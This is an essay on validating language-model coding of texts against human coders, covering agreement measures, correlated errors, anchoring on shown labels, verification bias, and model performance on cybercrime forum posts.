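| Alpha between a model and the humans, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
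| Model matches one human, when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| Model matches one human, when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other. The models also did badly where the humans did.

To get the last two rows, the researchers set aside one human's codes and sorted the texts by whether the other two humans agreed. They then checked how often each model matched the set-aside codes, and repeated this for each human. Models matched the third human much less often on texts the other two had coded differently. The models also disagreed more with each other on those texts.

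In the group with lower agreement, every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the humans at least slightly more than the humans agreed with each other. We should expect this if people make random slips and a model is consistent. Suppose two people each give the most natural reading of a text 80% of the time and slip at random on the rest. On a yes-or-no code, they will match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of texts. A model that always gives the most natural reading will match each of them on 80%.

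Crowd workers agreed with the three researchers consistently less than the models did, so whether a model is as good as a human coder depends a great deal on which humans it is compared with. The researchers recruited 165 crowd workers online and gave each person 20 texts from one study, half of them texts on which the models agreed most and half on which they agreed least. In two of the studies, crowd workers agreed with each other only 60% of the time on the texts on which the models agreed most, while the three researchers did so 93% of the time.

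The human benchmark in this study was low. The researchers had no training or practice rounds for the codebooks, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more often and might have outperformed the models. With 100 texts per study, the alphas for rare concepts are also unstable. In four studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the humans agreed on more than 85% of texts.

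The codebooks may also have given the models an advantage. The researchers wrote them from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they then tested, and models may find a model's wording easier to follow. To check, they repeated the test on three more datasets for which they had detailed coding instructions from other researchers. For nostalgia in political language, GPT-5.5's alpha with the original coders was 0.54, compared with 0.56 among those coders. For a 12-category dataset on political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.64 and 0.67 with the original labels, while the three researchers averaged 0.46. The result doesn't seem to depend on codebooks written with a model's help, although weaker models fell behind on these datasets.

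*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found much the same with different material. A model labelled how chatbots responded when users disagreed with them. On one category, its kappa with an expert was 0.52, and the kappa between two experts was 0.54. But matching humans who disagree this often is a modest achievement, and neither the model's labels nor the experts' would be reliable enough to support a fine distinction.

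### When agreement is low but a blind judge sees no difference

*Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) reports that models agreed with humans much less than humans agreed with each other, yet an expert who compared the models' codes with the humans' liked them equally. Three trained people and five models coded 2,560 messages from an AI service for schoolteachers, and could apply any number of 72 codes to each message. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.52 between humans and 0.30 between models and humans, so the models failed by the usual standard.

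The researchers then brought in an expert with teaching experience and a doctorate in education who had taken no part in the coding. In each comparison, the expert saw a message with two sets of codes, without knowing where either came from, and chose the better set. The expert had a preference in 515 of the 555 comparisons between a human and a model, choosing the human codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's codes 250 times (48.5%). That difference could easily be due to chance.

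An even split could also mean that the expert was choosing almost at random. The results for individual models make that unlikely:

| Model | Jaccard similarity with humans | How often the expert preferred the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37% |

Each percentage comes from just over 100 comparisons and could be off by about ten points, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance. The overall tie between models and humans depends on which models the researchers included. The models would have been ahead with only the top two included and behind with only the bottom two.

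The table also suggests that agreement with human coders is more useful than the paper's title implies. The three models that agreed most with the humans were also the three the expert liked best. Agreement therefore separated the stronger models from the weaker ones, although it was misleading about whether the humans were better than the models.

One reason may be that the three coders had calibrated together over three rounds, discussing borderline cases and settling on conventions. The models got the coders' written definitions but not those discussions. Shared conventions make coders agree more with each other, even if the conventions are bad. For a code about skills in English classes, the humans agreed with each other fairly well (0.48). But in disputed cases, the expert backed the code 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% of the time when a human had. Liu and colleagues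 conclude that the humans had applied it too rarely.

On other codes, the models were more often wrong. On the code for adapting a task to students at different levels, the expert backed the human coders 86% of the time and the models 27%. The researchers list 12 codes on which the expert consistently favoured the models and 15 on which people are still needed. These lists are tentative because half of the codes had 18 or fewer disputed cases.

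These results depend on one expert's judgment. Nobody measured how often a second expert would have made the same choices, and the researchers accept that another might have sided with the human coders. The expert may also have preferred longer lists of codes because they look more thorough, which could explain some of the models' success. The three models that did best assigned between 1.6 and 2.1 codes per message, against 1.5 for the humans, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages with no code. The study therefore shows that low agreement with humans doesn't prove that a model codes badly, but it can't establish that the models code as well as trained people.

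### Model error, human error or an unclear rule

Suppose the model and the human coder disagree on three posts from the electronics forum. In the first, a member jokes that the shop "robbed" him by charging full price, and the model wrongly codes the post as a victim report. The second is a long post about battery life that mentions in its last line that the seller took the money and never sent the charger. The human coder, near the end of a long day, wrongly codes it as 0. The third is the post about the phone seller whose account vanished, for which either code was defensible until the supervisor added a rule.

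When a model and a human coder disagree, the chance that the human is wrong depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the human codes are wrong on 2% of posts, so that even a perfect model would match them on only 98%. If a model is wrong on 20% of posts and its mistakes are unrelated to the human ones, the two will disagree on about 21% of posts, and the human will be wrong in only 8% of those disagreements. If the model is instead wrong on 3% of posts, they will disagree on about 5%, and the human will be wrong in 40% of the disagreements. Treating every mismatch as a model error was a reasonable shortcut for GPT-3.5, but it is a bad one for a model that is nearly as accurate as the coders.

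The calculation leaves out posts on which both are wrong, since those produce no disagreement.

#### Checking against an outside fact

The clearest way to find out who is wrong is to compare both codes with something that doesn't depend on anyone's reading. The tweet study described earlier used politicians' party membership for this. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, extended that work to 11 countries. GPT-4 identified the party correctly for 93.4% of the American messages, again doing better than the human coders. It was less accurate in the other countries, but still more accurate than classifiers trained on thousands of labelled messages from each country. Only the American part included human coders, so we don't know how local experts would have done in the other ten.

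If Törnberg had used the experts' answers as the reference labels, every tweet that GPT-4 got right and the experts got wrong would have counted as an error by GPT-4. A model can't score higher than human coders in a test that treats their codes as correct.

But guessing an author's party is somewhat different from coding a text. Some of the messages were birthday wishes or other personal notes with no sign of party. A careful coder with a normal codebook would mark those as unclear, whereas a lucky or well-informed guess counted as correct in this task. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 knew a lot about American politics and could apply that knowledge, but weaker evidence of how well it applies codes such as "victim report".

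#### Looking at what other people do

When no outside fact can settle a disagreement, more human coders can help. If several people independently give a post the same code and the model gives another, the most likely explanation is a model error. Green and colleagues found a clear example with comments that attacked what someone had written rather than the person who wrote it. Crowd workers who had passed a quiz agreed well on which comments did this (an alpha of 0.76). Given a similar yes-or-no question, GPT-4 found 74% of these comments, but only 17% of the comments it picked out were such attacks. It often mistook insults aimed at a person for attacks on a comment. It also missed veiled insults. For example, it explained "Let's go Brandon", a euphemism for an obscene insult to Joe Biden, as support for somebody called Brandon.

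If people also disagree about the post, the cause is harder to identify. Nakamura and colleagues interpret the shared pattern of disagreement as a sign that the text or the rule is ambiguous. That is plausible, but a post can also be hard to code and still have a right answer. For example, careless people and weak models can both miss a crucial line at the end of a long post, even if its meaning is clear to anyone who reads it properly. Their comparison can't distinguish ambiguous posts from difficult ones because it records only that coders differed.

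#### Changing the rule and coding again

A better way to test whether a rule is unclear is to clarify it and see whether the disagreements go away. Nakamura and colleagues did this for one of their weakest tasks, identifying texts about domestic politics in a rival country. They wrote clearer definitions and said what to include, what to exclude and how to handle mixed cases. Alpha among the three humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the humans, although two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

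The human coders' improvement probably overstates the effect of the new rules. The same three people wrote the revised codebook and then recoded the same 100 texts, so they already knew the texts and the reasoning behind each rule. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is stronger evidence that the old codebook was at fault.

Higher agreement doesn't always mean better coding. For example, requiring coders to mark every doubtful text as 0 would make them agree more, but it might exclude much of what the researcher wanted to count.

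The wording of a prompt can change how closely a model matches human coders. In *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification*, GPT-4o looked for Reddit replies that asked someone to clarify what they had said, which linguists call "other-initiations of repair". When the researchers used that term in the prompt, F1 was 0.61. When they changed it to "clarification requests", F1 rose to 0.77 against the same human codes. The category's label had caused the lower score, but a researcher who stopped at that score would have blamed the model's ability.

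#### Reading the disagreements

In the same study, researchers went through the disagreements by hand. They used three sets of 1,500 texts that people had already coded: diary paragraphs that might report someone's speech, the Reddit replies, and complaints to hospitals, which coders had rated for the harm caused by medical mistakes.

Some disagreements were the model's mistakes. GPT-4o did not follow an instruction to count rhetorical questions as clarification requests, and it overrated harm when a patient had been gravely ill, even if the hospital's mistake was small. In other cases, the researchers looked again and decided that the human code was wrong. Other disagreements involved borderline texts. For example, "My friend thinks the concert is going to be sold out" might repeat the friend's words, which the codebook counted as reported speech, or only summarise an opinion, which it did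 not.

The errors on the hospital complaints matter most because they were all in the same direction. A model that confuses serious illness with serious mistakes would make hospitals with sicker patients look more dangerous.

Knowing what each coder was reacting to helps explain a disagreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, had problems because its coders labelled whole sentences without recording which words led to each label, and because its guidelines didn't say whether implied judgements counted. Asking coders for the relevant words would have exposed both problems. Models can give reasons too, but Green and colleagues and Törnberg both warn that these are after-the-fact rationalisations. Such reasons can reveal an unclear phrase in the codebook, but a persuasive reason doesn't prove that the code is right.

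### Should human codes remain the standard?

Nakamura and colleagues argue that human codes should no longer automatically be preferred when a model disagrees. They see "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding" on grounds of quality if capable models agree with people as well as people agree with each other and struggle with the same texts. Liu and colleagues add that human coders can agree because they share a bias. Human coding also varies in quality. In Törnberg's early trials on Mechanical Turk, before he added strict quality checks, the crowd workers were no more accurate than chance.

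The best argument for keeping human coding as the standard is that the researcher decides what a category means. A study of fraud victims needs posts that fit its definition of a victim, and a model's classifications are relevant only if they match that definition. Human codes reflect it, though imperfectly. Even Nakamura and colleagues rely on human codes to decide which models are good enough. They tell researchers to code a small sample by hand first and to drop any model whose agreement with humans is well below the agreement among humans.

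Models also code in similar ways, so comparing them with each other is a poor way to check their accuracy. In the study of teachers' messages, similarity between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68, so every pair agreed more than models and humans did on average. When all five models gave a message the same code, a human had also given it 63% of the time, compared with 12% when only one model did. Consensus among models is therefore a useful signal, but by the human standard it would have been wrong in more than a third of cases. Of the codes that humans assigned, 32% were not assigned by any model, and researchers who compared only the models with each other would not have found them.

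Another risk is that researchers change their coding standard to match the model. In the diary study, the researchers were still writing their codebook when GPT counted verbs such as "promise" and "apologise" as reported speech. They decided that GPT was right, changed their definition and recoded the diaries. The new definition may well have been better, but each change of this kind also makes the model look more accurate. The researchers warn that people could end up fitting their codebook to whatever the model produces.

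When a model and a human coder label a post differently, I think somebody should reread the post against the codebook without assuming the coder is right. If the difference is over what the category means, the study has to use the researcher's definition, or it will measure something else.

How much weight to give a model's disagreement with human coders depends on evidence from the task at hand. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* recommends checking, for every new task, whether the model does better than trained non-experts. The results above come mostly from political texts, classroom requests and ordinary social media, so they may not hold on criminal forums, where writers may be hiding what they mean. Some posts will remain unclear however many times coders reread them. For those, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range of possible results instead of forcing each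 post into a category.

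## How should the check be set up so that agreement means something?

Agreement between two coders is good evidence that a code is right only if the coders tend to make different mistakes. Suppose two coders each get 90% of yes-or-no codes right, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are then right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of posts and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They agree on 82% of posts, and 98.8% of the agreed codes (81/82) are right.

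If instead both are wrong on the same 6% of posts, and each is wrong alone on another 4%, they agree on 92% of posts. That looks better, but only 93.5% of the agreed codes (86/92) are right.

| Posts that both get wrong | Agreement | Agreed codes that are right | One coder's errors that show up as disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 3% | 86% | 96.5% | 70% |
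| 6% | 92% | 93.5% | 40% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 0% |

The coders are equally accurate in every row. As they share more errors, agreement rises and the check catches less. In the last row, the second coder effectively duplicates the first. A researcher can't tell from percent agreement or kappa which row a study is in.

### Where shared errors come from

Coders can make the same errors even if they don't see each other's codes. A human and a model read the same post with the same codebook, so a missing definition can lead both to the wrong code. In the political science texts described earlier, models and people tended to have trouble with the same passages.

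Two models may share even more errors. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 classify 100 moments from online maths tutoring by why the student had gone wrong. The models' kappas were 0.76 to 0.78 with each other, but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human reference labels. All three overused the code "conceptual gap", and the models chose it 35% of the time when the humans had decided that a transcript held too little evidence for any diagnosis. A majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.57 with the humans, slightly below the best single model's.

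The two human coders' kappa was only 0.59 before they discussed their differences, so some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible. But three matching answers from the models were clearly much weaker evidence than three matching answers from independent coders.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much less. Nine models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the correlation:

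> effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Some of the 51 may have had faulty reference labels, but in about half of the mistakes on them, the models reported a contradiction where there was none, which suggests a shared bias.

Choosing better models doesn't prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes grow more similar as models become more capable. But in *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models agreed with each other much less than human coders did, and the best pair had a kappa of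 0.60. The number of shared errors depends on the task, so researchers need to measure it on their own posts.

Coders also share errors when one of them sees the other's code. Researchers can prevent this by having the model code blind, instead of asking it to confirm the human code or showing a human the model's code. The prompt should contain the codebook and the post, but nothing that reveals the human code. Researchers can easily leak a code by accident, for example by pasting in a whole spreadsheet row or using posts from the validation sample as examples in the prompt.

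### When the model sees the human code

Few researchers have directly tested what happens when a model is shown a human code and asked to confirm it. The nearest test uses labels from a classifier or from the experimenters. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) used 441 marketing messages that humans had sorted into three categories, from compliant to prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 66% of those 222 messages when it did not see the classifier's label, and on 82% when the prompt included it. The share it labelled correctly fell from 22% to 11%.

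If a model behaved the same way with human codes, a blind check would flag about 17 of 50 wrong codes for rereading, and a check in which the model saw the human codes would flag about 9. The 66% also shows the limits of blind coding, since the two models made many of the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers.

Showing the model a label can also make it change a right answer to a wrong one. For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the prompt. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. Of the 167 messages it had coded correctly without seeing a label, it switched to the wrong label on 17. When the researchers told it to disregard earlier labels, accuracy was 74% with or without the wrong label. But a similar warning did not help in a separate test with numerical scores, so researchers shouldn't rely on such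 warnings.

The experiment differs from a check on human coding in several ways. The prompt also described each message as a revision and gave an attempt number, which may account for some of the effect. The label was always wrong, whereas most human codes are right. The test also doesn't show whether a newer model would give more or less weight to a code it was told came from a person.

Reviewing an earlier code can still improve it. In *AI Annotation Orchestration* (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash coded 1,881 messages from volunteer maths tutors, giving each message one of 11 codes, such as "giving praise" or "prompting". Each model then reviewed its own codes and those of the other two, and could keep or change them.

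| Procedure | Average kappa with the reference labels |
|---|---|
| No review | 0.32 |
| Model reviews its own codes | 0.64 |
| Model reviews another model's codes | 0.44 |

The effect of reviewing another model's codes depended on the pair. Gemini often improved Claude's codes, while GPT-5 sometimes made Gemini's worse.

These gains are large, but there are two reasons for caution. One researcher and Gemini had each coded all the messages, and every code they agreed on became a reference label without further review. An outside reviewer settled the other 501 messages and sided with Gemini on 53% of them. Because the labels were made this way, Gemini's original codes match about 88% of them. Ahtisham and colleagues accept that this could favour models, but note that Gemini didn't clearly outscore the other two when it coded the messages again for the experiment. Their averages are also slightly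 inconsistent. They report means of 0.77 for Gemini, 0.73 for GPT-5 and more than 0.60 for Claude after self-review, which would average at least 0.70, not 0.64.

The study also had no condition in which a model coded the messages a second time without seeing its first answer, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from reviewing that answer rather than rereading the message.

Even if a model's codes improve when it reviews them, each reviewed code is still only one coder's judgment. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) call checking one AI system's output with another "circular validation," because it can amplify biases that the systems share. Researchers can use self-review to produce the model's final code, but they still need to compare that code with one from a person who hasn't seen it.

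### When a human sees the model's code

The best evidence on this design comes from an experiment with 410 crowd workers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). The experiment mainly used 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing Covid-19 and vaccination, and a codebook with 20 labels. Five people coded each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and others did not.

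The groups that didn't see GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the labels it had suggested. The groups that saw them chose 81% to 87%, whether or not the screen showed that they came from an AI. All five people chose a suggested label 8% of the time without seeing it, and 28% to 38% of the time after seeing it.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of human labels to score the model. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, even though GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases. A Llama model's F1 rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when it was scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

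The suggestions also changed what a researcher would have found. People working alone applied the label "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal motives for getting vaccinated. When people saw GPT-4's suggestions, they applied it to 19 quotes, and it tied for second most common.

The model's higher F1 can't show that the labels improved, because the researchers scored the model against labels it had influenced. Agreement among the human coders can't show this either, because five people who have all seen the same suggestion aren't judging independently. The suggestions may still have helped people notice things they would have missed. The task was subjective, and crowd workers without help are an imperfect standard. The experiment didn't test experts, who may be harder to sway than crowd workers.

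The suggestions didn't save time either. People spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote when working alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, although they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

People also accept wrong suggestions on factual tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check carbon emissions figures, presented as AI output, against tables in company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants accepted more wrong figures if they had to supply the right figure after each rejection. This suggests that rejecting a model's code for a post should take no more effort than accepting it. A form that accepts a code with one click but asks for a new code and a reason after a rejection will probably make the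 model look better than it is.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a much weaker effect. Two people checked a model's emotion labels on 40 short texts and agreed with the model 70% to 80% of the time. When the researchers removed the labels, agreement fell only slightly, and the work took about 50% longer. A study of two people and 40 texts is weak evidence against the larger experiments, but the extra time shows why researchers are tempted to leave the labels visible.

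A quick review can still be useful if the researcher describes it accurately. For *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of public comments on proposed US regulations, one person reviewed a sample of model labels and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided (95%). The paper calls this a verification check, not a blind re-annotation, so readers know that the 95% is the share of labels the reviewer accepted.

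### When a human checks only what the model flagged

Some researchers have a human check only the posts that the model flagged, which, as noted earlier, measures precision but not recall.

Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests on Civitai, a website where users offer payment for AI-generated images and the tools to make them. They wanted to count the requests for deepfakes, which they defined as media showing identifiable real people. GPT-4.1 sorted the 2,752 requests without explicit example images into eight themes and flagged 315 as deepfakes. A human reviewed all 315 and rejected 16 that didn't involve a real person, so precision was 299/315, or 95%.

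The other 2,437 requests didn't get the same review. If 1% of them were deepfake requests, GPT-4.1 missed about 24 and its recall was 92%. If 5% were, it missed about 122 and its recall was 71%. Either way, the human would have rejected 16 of the flagged requests.

The study has some evidence on missed cases from a pilot used to choose a model. A human coded 150 randomly chosen requests, and GPT-4.1 found all 12 deepfake requests among them. With only 12 cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 76% to 100%.

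The evidence is weaker still for the roughly 2,100 requests with explicit example images. GPT models consistently refused prompts that contained the most explicit images, so Ghosh and colleagues submitted only the titles and descriptions of these requests. GPT-4.1 flagged 31, and the human rejected 7 of them. The model would have missed any request that identified its target only through a photograph, and the pilot didn't cover this group. The final count was 299 deepfake requests without explicit images and 24 with them. Some of that difference may be because GPT-4.1 classified the second group without the images, so the 24 is best read as a minimum.

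The researchers limited human review for a good reason, which was to expose as few people as possible to disturbing material. But they would have learned more about recall, at little extra risk, if someone had read a random sample of the unflagged requests without explicit images.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancer in the men below it. If researchers calculate accuracy from the biopsied patients alone, they will overestimate the test's sensitivity (the medical term for recall), as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains.

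Checking a few unflagged posts helps, but rare categories need a large sample. In the forum sample of 1,000 posts, the model flagged 60, of which 35 were real victim reports, and missed 15 among the other 940, so its true recall was 70%. If a researcher reads 100 of those 940, there is nearly a one in five chance that the 100 contain no missed reports, which would make the estimated recall 100%. If they contain one, the estimate is 79%, and if they contain three, it is 55%.

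*CompOrca* (2026) is a good example of a two-sided check. A model judged five times whether each answer in a large dataset complied with the user's request. Without seeing these verdicts, humans then coded 150 answers that the model had always called compliant, 150 that it had always called non-compliant and 150 on which its verdicts varied. The researchers weighted the results by how common each group was in the dataset. The unanimous verdicts matched the human codes 97% of the time. But the majority verdict matched them 45% of the time when one of the five verdicts was "non-compliant", and 39% of the time when two were.

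### Blind coding, then a judge who can't see the sources

In a sound check, the human coders and the model work separately. The researcher finishes the codebook and the prompt using posts outside the validation sample, then gives the coders and the model the same validation sample. The coders save their codes before anyone opens the model's output, and the researcher calculates agreement from these first codes. Two humans should code at least part of the sample.

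The next step depends on the purpose of the check. If the aim is to measure the model, the human coders should settle their own disagreements before they see the model's codes. Cohn and colleagues did this, and their two coders took about 90 minutes to resolve 29 disputed items. If the aim is to find mistakes in the human codes, the items where the model disagrees with them are a good place to look. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's output only after making their own first judgement, and an expert then ruled on the disagreements. The model had caught some things that people overlooked, such as an Italian speaker's complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian.

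Whoever settles the disagreements between humans and the model should not know which code is the model's. The researcher can label the two codes A and B in random order for each post and remove any written reasons, since a model's prose is often easy to recognise. The judge also needs the options "both defensible" and "neither", which the blinded expert in Liu and colleagues' study had. The safest choice is a judge who didn't code the posts and who writes down their own code before seeing A and B.

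Hiding whether a person or a model assigned each label makes the judge fairer, but it doesn't fix an unclear codebook. In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), three psychology experts compared human and GPT-4 labels for 101 texts on which the two differed, without knowing which label was which. Each expert chose the human and GPT-4 labels almost equally often, and the researchers concluded that the comparison couldn't establish which set was better.

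The judge should also code a random sample of the posts on which the human and the model agreed, again without seeing their code. Otherwise, errors that both made will stay in the reference labels and count as successes for the model. The two coders from the start of this section were each right 90% of the time and both wrong on the same 6% of posts. If a perfect judge saw only their disagreements, the model would score 96% instead of 90%. If the judge also read 200 of the agreed posts, about 13 would turn out to be miscoded, compared with two or three if the coders' errors were independent.

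## Where do models misread criminal posts?

Language models usually recognise what a criminal post is about. They make more mistakes when the code depends on what the writer is doing, such as offering stolen data or only retelling a news story about someone who did. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, but some errors come from codebooks that leave a term undefined, scripts that send the model only part of a thread, or writers who lie in their posts.

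Few studies have tested models on criminal posts, and most of the models they tested are now old or small. Their scores are weak evidence of how well current models perform, but the kinds of error they made are still worth knowing.

### High accuracy, missed targets

Clairoux-Trépanier, Beauchamp and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Large Language Models (LLM) for Cyber Threat Intelligence (CTI)*, tested GPT-3.5 on three cybercrime forums, XSS, Exploit.in and RAMP. They defined a conversation as everything posted in one thread on one day. For each conversation, the model filled in ten fields: a summary, a list of technologies, a list of industries and seven yes-or-no codes. Most instructions were a single line, such as "An actor is selling something." Two coders then checked more than 700 of these conversations.

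The model was right 96% of the time, averaged over the ten fields. The researchers also published the counts for each yes-or-no code, so we can calculate kappa.

| Code | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an organisation's network is for sale | 99% | 96% | 95% | 0.95 |
| Something is for sale | 96% | 91% | 99% | 0.92 |
| Geopolitics | 96% | 92% | 98% | 0.91 |
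| A software flaw can be exploited remotely | 97% | 95% | 82% | 0.86 |
| A large organisation is a target | 95% | 96% | 81% | 0.85 |
| A software flaw is being actively exploited | 97% | 75% | 94% | 0.82 |
| Critical infrastructure is a target | 93% | 85% | 68% | 0.71 |

A security analyst would care more about critical infrastructure and active exploitation than about most other codes. For critical infrastructure, GPT-3.5 and the coders agreed on 572 of 617 conversations, or 92.7%. Chance alone would give 74.7%, so kappa is (0.927 − 0.747) / (1 − 0.747), or 0.71. For active exploitation, they agreed on 683 of 702 conversations, chance would give 84.9%, and kappa is 0.82. These figures are respectable for GPT-3.5, but the model missed a third of the conversations about attacks on critical infrastructure, and a quarter of its warnings about active exploitation were false.

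The true recall was probably even lower because of how the researchers chose the conversations. They began with 500, but some codes had very few positive results, so they added randomly chosen conversations until the model had marked at least 50 "true" and 50 "false" for each code.

Adding extra flagged conversations to a sample inflates the model's measured recall but doesn't distort its precision. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that the model flagged correctly, and a random selection of them should contain about the same share as the full set. Recall is the share of all relevant cases that the model found. The extra conversations add cases it found without a matching number of cases it missed, because the missed cases are among the conversations it didn't flag.

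For active exploitation, the model flagged 64 of the 702 conversations, or 9%, and was right about 48 of them. It missed 3 cases among the other 638. If it flagged only 2% of ordinary conversations, then out of 10,000 it would flag 200 and be right about 150. At the same rate of misses, it would overlook about 46 cases among the other 9,800. Recall would then be 150/196, or about 76%, instead of the 94% measured in the sample. For critical infrastructure, the model flagged 13% of the sample. If it flagged 5% of ordinary conversations, recall would fall from 68% to about 42%. The 2% and 5% rates are guesses, but the sample does overstate recall. The researchers could have corrected this by weighting flagged and unflagged conversations by how common each group was, as *CompOrca* did.

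The coders also read the model's summary before they read the conversation and made their own codes, which they then compared with the model's. A summary that describes something as a sale can influence how people read the conversation. The two coders agreed 95% of the time, but this is less impressive because both had seen the same summary. Three of the study's authors also work for Flare, the security company whose platform supplied the conversations. For these reasons, the results are best read as the upper end of what GPT-3.5 could do.

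### When a model repeats its mistakes

*Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) used a later model, GPT-4.1, on a much larger set of posts. The posts came from the leaked database of nulled.io, a forum where people traded cracked accounts and hacking tools and also talked about films and video games. The model sorted the opening posts of 121,032 threads by how openly the author disclosed crime.

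| Label | Meaning | Share of opening posts |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | May help crime, or legality depends on context | 40.7% |
| Benign | No illegal or questionable activity | 30.0% |
| Crime-related | Openly offers, seeks or promotes something illegal | 25.6% |
| Unclear | Too little information | 3.7% |

Four researchers labelled 100 posts by hand and met several times to settle disagreements. GPT-4.1 matched 83 of the 100 labels, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. The researchers had also tried different prompts to get the best score on their reference labels, so 83% is probably slightly too high. Even if it is exactly right, about 20,600 threads have the wrong label.

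The researchers then ran the model ten times on another 100 threads, and any two runs agreed on 95% of the labels on average. This shows that the model is consistent, as they say, but not that its labels are correct. If two runs were each right 83% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would match on at most 72% of threads. The 95% agreement means that the model makes mostly the same mistakes every time, so running it again and taking a majority vote would correct very few of them.

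Most of the errors were one level off, such as "benign" for a grey post. This matters for the study's finding that users who change level tend to move one level at a time. If a user wrote only grey posts and the model mislabelled 17% of them, half as benign and half as crime-related, about 30% of successive pairs of posts would seem to show a change of level, nearly always by one level. Some of the gradual escalation in the results could therefore be labelling error.

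### Good on the topic, poor on the detail

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) report the worst result in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of how cybercriminals use AI. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts and messages from underground forums and chat channels, for threads about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in plain language and letting a model write it. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to sort 97,895 threads into five categories, and ran it on their own computers so that the data never left their control.

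| Label | Threads |
|---|---|
| Vibe coding helped the writer overcome a barrier | 106 |
| Vibe coding changed how the writer works | 244 |
| About vibe coding in general | 432 |
| Writer uses vibe coding | 1,821 |
| Other | 95,292 |

Two researchers read the 2,603 threads that the model had put in the first four categories. About 80% were relevant to AI and vibe coding, and the rest had nothing to do with either. The model's choice among the four categories was "almost universally inaccurate", so the researchers merged them into one. They describe these figures as rough impressions, since they were testing a way to find threads to read rather than measuring the model, but they are unlikely to have misjudged a failure on nearly every thread.

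A pilot hadn't revealed the problem. The researchers had checked the model's labels on 100 threads and found them acceptable, but fewer than five of those threads had either of the two rarest labels. The model used those two labels on 350 threads in the full set, or 0.36%, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one such thread on average, and about 97 labelled "other". The researchers could tell from the pilot that the model recognised irrelevant threads, but not whether it could tell the relevant ones apart.

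The categories were probably part of the problem. Each thread got one label, but a thread has many writers. One may have used a coding assistant to get past a difficulty while another complains that such tools are useless. The categories also overlap, because anyone helped by vibe coding is also using it. A larger model might have done better, but it would still have had to choose one label for each thread.

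Hughes and colleagues considered rewriting the prompt but decided against it. They argue that repeatedly changing a prompt without knowing why a change helps isn't a defensible way to refine a research instrument. They have a point, since a prompt tuned on a few posts may suit only those posts. But a researcher can find out whether a new prompt works, without knowing why, by testing it on a validation sample with enough cases of each category.

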